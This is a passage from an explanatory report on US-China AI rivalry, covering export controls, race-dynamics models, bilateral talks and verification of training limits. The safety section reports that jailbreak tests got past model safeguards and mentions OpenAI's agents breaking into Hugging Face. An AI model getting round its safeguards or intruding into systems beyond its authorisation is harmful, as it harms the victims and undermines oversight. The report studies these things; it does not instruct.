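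Luong is right that chip controls do little to stop factories from using small models. The claim that the advantages compound is still a hypothesis, since the paper doesn't follow any model through several rounds of use and improvement. Robotics is the best place to look for this compounding, because robots need data about the physical world that the web doesn't contain. Two Chinese robot makers, AgiBot and Fourier, have already published training data.

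### China's own export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies and 17 in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out. The Commerce Ministry also stressed the risk of misuse, such as AI that writes and changes malicious software on its own.

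The draft restricts large models that meet any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the United States used in its abandoned control on model weights.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The parameter test applies to Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0. The result of the ranking test depends on which list officials use. 荣 counts DeepSeek V4-Pro among the top ten, but no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index on December 8.

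One of the tests for AI agents looks easy to meet. It requires an agent to break a job into 20 or more steps, divide up the work with at least 80% accuracy, and succeed at each step at least 90% of the time. If every step has to work and failures are independent, an agent that just passes would finish only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of its 20-step jobs.

The exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The ministry explained them in answers to reporters, reprinted in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

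| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or methods that are already public | Not covered |
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| New open-source release of a restricted technology | Automatic license |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | License required |

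The draft also bans some exports outright, including models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for defense or core government work.

Public comments closed on November 15, but a temporary duty to register began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The text, given in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also covers exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

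The clause on foreign control fits the case of Manus, a startup that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August.

For now, the draft would change little for open-weight developers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the announcement. But the draft would let the government stop future releases by making automatic licenses discretionary. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a stricter approach, limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according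 to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options that ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Rare earths have given Beijing much more bargaining power than its AI models. These metals go into magnets, motors and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least 50% owned by one or more of them. Cui recounts in *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that China's Commerce Ministry responded ten days later with new export controls.

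One of these controls resembled the American foreign direct product rule. From December 1, certain goods made outside China would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A $10,000 motor assembly could need a license if it contained $10 worth of Chinese rare earths. Geopolitechs reported that the lithography company ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments. In November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the two countries suspended the ownership rule and the new rare-earth controls for a year.

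The threat worked because other countries would need years to build enough refineries. China can't use its AI models the same way, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and most foreign customers could switch to an American model that is at least as good.

### Who leads on other measures

| Measure | United States | China | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Building future frontier models |
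| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion | Training models and serving users |
| Visits to leading US and Chinese chatbot sites, August 2025 | 93% | 7% | The consumer market |
| Share of people using AI, second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | Economic benefits |
| Open models published through 2025 | 622 | 337 | Influence over developers |
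| Workplace of top AI researchers, 2022 | 42% | 28% | Future discoveries |
| Electricity generated, 2024 (terawatt-hours) | About 4,400 | About 10,000 | Room for more data centers |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | 295,000 | Use in manufacturing |

**Investment.** The United States invests far more in AI than China, though private investment figures exaggerate its lead. Stanford HAI's 2026 index puts US private investment at 23 times China's, but this leaves out much Chinese state money and what companies like Alibaba spend from their own profits. US capital spending is about nine times China's, or less than four times if Bank of America's estimate of $98 billion for China is right.

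Downloads show which models developers try, but they are a poor measure of how much the models are used. One download can serve a million people or nobody, and automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. Many of the variants on Hugging Face are just compressed copies. Hugging Face also misses much of China's domestic use, because Beijing restricts access to the site and Chinese developers have their own alternatives. The number of published models depends on the counting rules. The table uses Epoch AI's data, while the Chinese government claimed that China had made 1,509 open releases by July 2025, more than any other country.

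**Use.** Website visits have the opposite bias, because they leave out American companies that run Qwen on their own servers and people who use a chatbot through a phone app. The figures for the share of people using AI come from Microsoft, whose data are weaker for China than for other countries.

Nobody has good data on which models businesses use worldwide. An investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz guessed that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Jin and colleagues think US patents understate business use of Chinese models, because companies may avoid naming them in legal documents. Trump threatened in July to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW, and this use could shrink quickly if Washington does so.

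**Electricity.** China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and so far its AI needs very little of it. If all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 ran nonstop and drew as much power as those in Huawei's Horinger data center (2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent), they would use about 37 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.4% of the country's supply. The chips in the United States would use about 139 terawatt-hours, or 3%, at OpenAI's rate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Power is therefore a bigger constraint for American companies, and China's surplus will matter more if the country can get many more chips. Cheap power alone doesn't attract customers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered data centers electricity discounts of up to half, yet only 20 to 30% of the capacity there was in use in 2025.

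**Researchers and papers.** China publishes the most AI papers, and Jin and colleagues found that its citation-weighted output has also risen sharply relative to America's. Papers are a poor guide to the frontier because the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. The figures for top researchers come from the think tank MacroPolo, are four years old, and cover authors at a leading AI conference. Nearly half had earned their first degrees in China, so the American lead depended heavily on immigrants.

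The International Federation of Robotics counts robots that weld, lift and assemble. Most of them follow fixed programs and don't use a language model. China's lead of nearly nine to one reflects the size of its manufacturing sector and how many places it has to try AI there, but it doesn't measure how many of the robots have become more capable through AI.

### Leading in adoption while trailing in ability

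A country can lead in adoption with weaker models because most tasks don't need the best one. For a given task, the better model is worth its higher price only if a failure costs more than:

difference in price ÷ difference in failure rate

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and fails 5% of the time, while a weaker one costs 10 cents and fails 10% of the time. The frontier model costs 90 cents more per task and avoids one failure in every 20 tasks on average, so it is worth buying if a failure costs more than $18. A bad answer to a question about a hotel booking usually costs less than that. A missed flaw in a bank's software can cost millions, so the bank should pay for the better model even if its advantage is small.

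By December 2026, some American models were both stronger and cheaper per task than the leading Chinese ones, so price is no longer a reason for people who only want answers to choose a Chinese model. A company still has good reasons to choose one if it wants to modify the model, keep its data in-house or avoid the risk of the US government cutting off its access.

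## Does the contest make AI more dangerous, and can the two governments agree on limits?

The contest probably makes AI more dangerous, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to cut back on safety work. Nobody knows by how much, and American companies would still be racing each other if China dropped out. The two governments have agreed to hold talks, warn each other about serious incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. They haven't agreed to limit the training of powerful models, and neither could yet check whether the other was keeping to such a limit.

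### Is it a race?

People who call it a race usually think the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Some Chinese executives are just as ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his was aiming for superintelligence.

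Others think that Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy, and that the race is partly a story told by Washington and American companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help start one. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission for proposing a Manhattan Project without showing that China had one. American companies also have something to gain from talk of a race. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", in a submission that also asked for relief from state AI laws.

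The Chinese government's actions fit the economic view better. Its AI Plus policy has no target for building the best model, and in 2026 it held back imports of Nvidia's H200 that its companies wanted. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the contest within a few years would be unlikely to turn away the best chips it could legally buy. It may still want to lead in the long run, and its attitude could be changing. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) said Anthropic's Mythos was among Beijing's priorities for the talks. Still, a government that believes it is in a race will hurry even if the other government does not share that belief.

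### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how a race can erode safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and everyone is exposed to the result:

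chance of disaster = 1 − winner's safety

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − enmity if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.8 and a Chinese team has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. The Chinese team gets nothing if it loses, so it drops its safety to 0 and scores 0.5. The American team can then afford a safety of just under 0.3. It wins, and the chance of disaster is about 70%, although with no rival it would have chosen full safety. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the general rule is:

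winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If enmity is 0.5, the American team can raise its safety to 0.6 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The Chinese team could win by choosing a safety just under 0.3, but its payoff would be just under 0.3, and it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the Americans win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that promise to share extreme profits. Sharing makes losing less bad, so it has a similar effect to lower enmity.

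The most surprising result is that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. These are the average chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range:

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
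| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how strong it is loses little by being careful, since it may be far ahead or far behind anyway. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader with a rival close behind must cut safety to stay ahead. In the bottom row, though, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader can see when it has room to be careful.

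Adding teams also increases the danger. With capabilities between 0 and 1, enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster in the model is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The modelled risk therefore depends on whether the teams are two countries, the United States and China, or five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

Both teams would gain from an agreement to be careful. In the 50% case, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 if both promised full safety. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.8 could raise its payoff to 0.54, so each needs a way to check on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could nevertheless lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. This is most plausible if both governments come to think that the winner would probably lose control of its AI.

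The model leaves out a great deal. In it, each team chooses once, so nobody can slow down, watch the rival and respond. Followers can't copy the leader, although Chinese companies do this through distillation. Safety is only a disadvantage, although customers want AI models that do what they are told. Only the winner can cause a disaster, although criminals could do serious harm with a weaker AI model that anyone can download.

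Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race over many rounds, and those that skip safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the earlier result because ignorance can make a team more careful in a single contest, while a lasting agreement to slow down requires each side to see what the other is doing.

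### How much time does a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner and others argue that a large American lead would make AI safer, because the leader could spend part of it on safety work. The Armstrong model supports this, since the winner's safety rises with its lead. How much time the lead buys depends on how far the leader slows down:

months until China catches up = 12 × lead in points ÷ (China's yearly gain − America's yearly gain)

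American models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a six-month lead is about 7 points. Chinese models have gained perhaps 8.5 points a year.

| American pace after slowing | If China gains 8.5 points a year | If China gains 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 10 months | 6 months |
| Half speed (7 points a year) | 56 months | 12 months |

A three-month lead would give half as much time in each case. Slowing to half speed uses up the lead much more gradually than stopping, which is a good reason not to treat a full pause as the only alternative to racing. A slowdown might also delay the Chinese companies that learn from new American models.

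Nobody can say how long a lead would be enough, because nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. The present lead is long enough for some specific tasks. Anthropic, for example, took three and a half months to go from giving its staff Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 with extra safeguards. A research problem that took five years to solve would outlast the lead in every case except perhaps the slowest.

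The lead over China also doesn't belong to any one company. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview, and it was nearly as good, so if Anthropic had stopped for six months, an American rival would have overtaken it long before a Chinese one did. To use the national lead for a pause, the American companies would have to agree to one, or the government would have to order it.

Leading AI companies have sometimes delayed their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of safety testing. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 to avoid speeding up competition, then released it after ChatGPT had sped up competition anyway. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before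 and would do so again. But most of the documented delays were to releases, and the companies kept working on their next models. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is strong evidence that the lead is not being used to slow down.

Opponents of regulation have cited the gap between American and Chinese models both when it was large and when it was small. When more than a thousand people called for a six-month pause in March 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, objected that a pause would benefit China. American models were then far ahead. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared to shrink the lead to weeks, Chow found Washington debating three questions: access to American models, restrictions on Chinese ones and the spread of US technology abroad. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted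 to preserve US leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If a large lead and a small one are both reasons not to regulate, the argument depends little on the size of the gap. Some rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would also slow development very little.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy, and that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. A large lead can also be dangerous. In the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), strong safety efforts often failed because a country that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its power. The games are better evidence of what the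 players expected than of what governments would do.

### Which country's developers are more careful?

The leading American companies do more than Chinese ones to prevent catastrophic misuse and publish more about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have frameworks that list dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the safeguards the company will apply. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to have such frameworks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed an international pledge in 2024 to publish a framework, but published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own safety commitments through an industry group in December 2024.

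The leading American models also do better in tests of safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

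Some American models have serious weaknesses as well. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both did badly when Far.ai, also a nonprofit, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects. It found hundreds. Both models are closed, so the companies can still patch them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google got a C, and xAI and Meta got Ds. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek also got Ds, and Alibaba got a D−. By that measure, the American companies differed from each other about as much as the leading ones differed from the Chinese companies.

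Strict refusals can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open models can stop far more attacks than they cause. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, while hospitals take longer to adapt.

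China's government requires more testing before release than the US government does, but Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but it isn't binding. Neither country closely checks open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risks reportedly don't cover them.

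### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start government talks on AI |
| July 2026 | Chengdu | Officials discuss distillation, with no concrete commitments from China |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | The United States proposes that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents |
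| September 23–25, 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI |

The Chengdu meeting that AsiaOne described was between the US Commerce Department and Chinese regulators. It was separate from the talks that the presidents had promised in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent originally expected those talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials left chip export controls out of the talks.

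As the Washington summit ended on September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described it as finishing without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both and said the next round would be in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

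The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

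Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear understanding but vaguer, because a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour would still technically be involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Another meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

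The two sides want different things from the talks. In May, Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching criminals and terrorists, which would mean limits on open weights. Beijing wanted to know how Washington would control future frontier models and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight ones. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses in areas such as cybersecurity. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say that even limited talks would teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

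Export controls make it harder for the two governments to agree on more limits. Pakistan belongs to the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July with 29 countries, and Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny others technology. Many Chinese officials probably see American proposals for limits as a way to do that, because a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead.

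### How could anyone check a limit on training?

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what large groups of them are doing and whether either country has undeclared ones. At 40% of an H100's top speed, a run of that size takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

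That is 29 days for 100,000 chips or about 290 days for 10,000. A site with 100,000 chips uses more than 100 megawatts and is hard to hide from satellites, but one with 10,000 could be mistaken for a factory.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check declared chips in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep detailed records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the recorded training to see whether it really produced those snapshots. They wouldn't need to check many:

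chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of chips breaking the rule)^(number of chips checked)

If 1% of a country's chips were used for a forbidden run, checking 300 of the country's chips would detect it 95% of the time. This assumes that the snapshots are hard to fake and the list of chips is complete.

China's list would be especially hard to complete. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of the compute in the country, and Epoch AI's estimate of them is uncertain by more than a hundred times the size of a hidden 10,000-chip cluster. Beijing would have to find these chips itself or let foreigners search for them, and the owners would have a strong reason not to disclose them.

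The limit would also have to be lowered regularly. If better methods triple what each operation achieves every year, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year will produce as good a model as 10²⁶ does now. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used only about 10²⁵ operations in pre-training, so a limit of 10²⁶ might not have affected it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop work on superintelligence, would set the limit at 10²⁴ and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. That would catch far more of the dangerous training, but inspectors would also have to watch universities and ordinary businesses.

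Neither government is likely to trust monitoring hardware from the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", after members of Congress proposed location tracking for exported chips. Inspectors from both countries would probably have to examine any monitoring hardware together, and it would have to show the size of a training run without exposing the model or its data.

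Because of these difficulties, several proposals start with smaller steps. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council to begin with rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and to build verification afterwards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an American standards body to test frontier models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, and thinks its methods could form the basis for international standards (Clark). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could share safety research and show each other how models misbehave. American and Chinese researchers could start this without inspecting data centers, though they would have to decide which safety methods also help a rival build better models.
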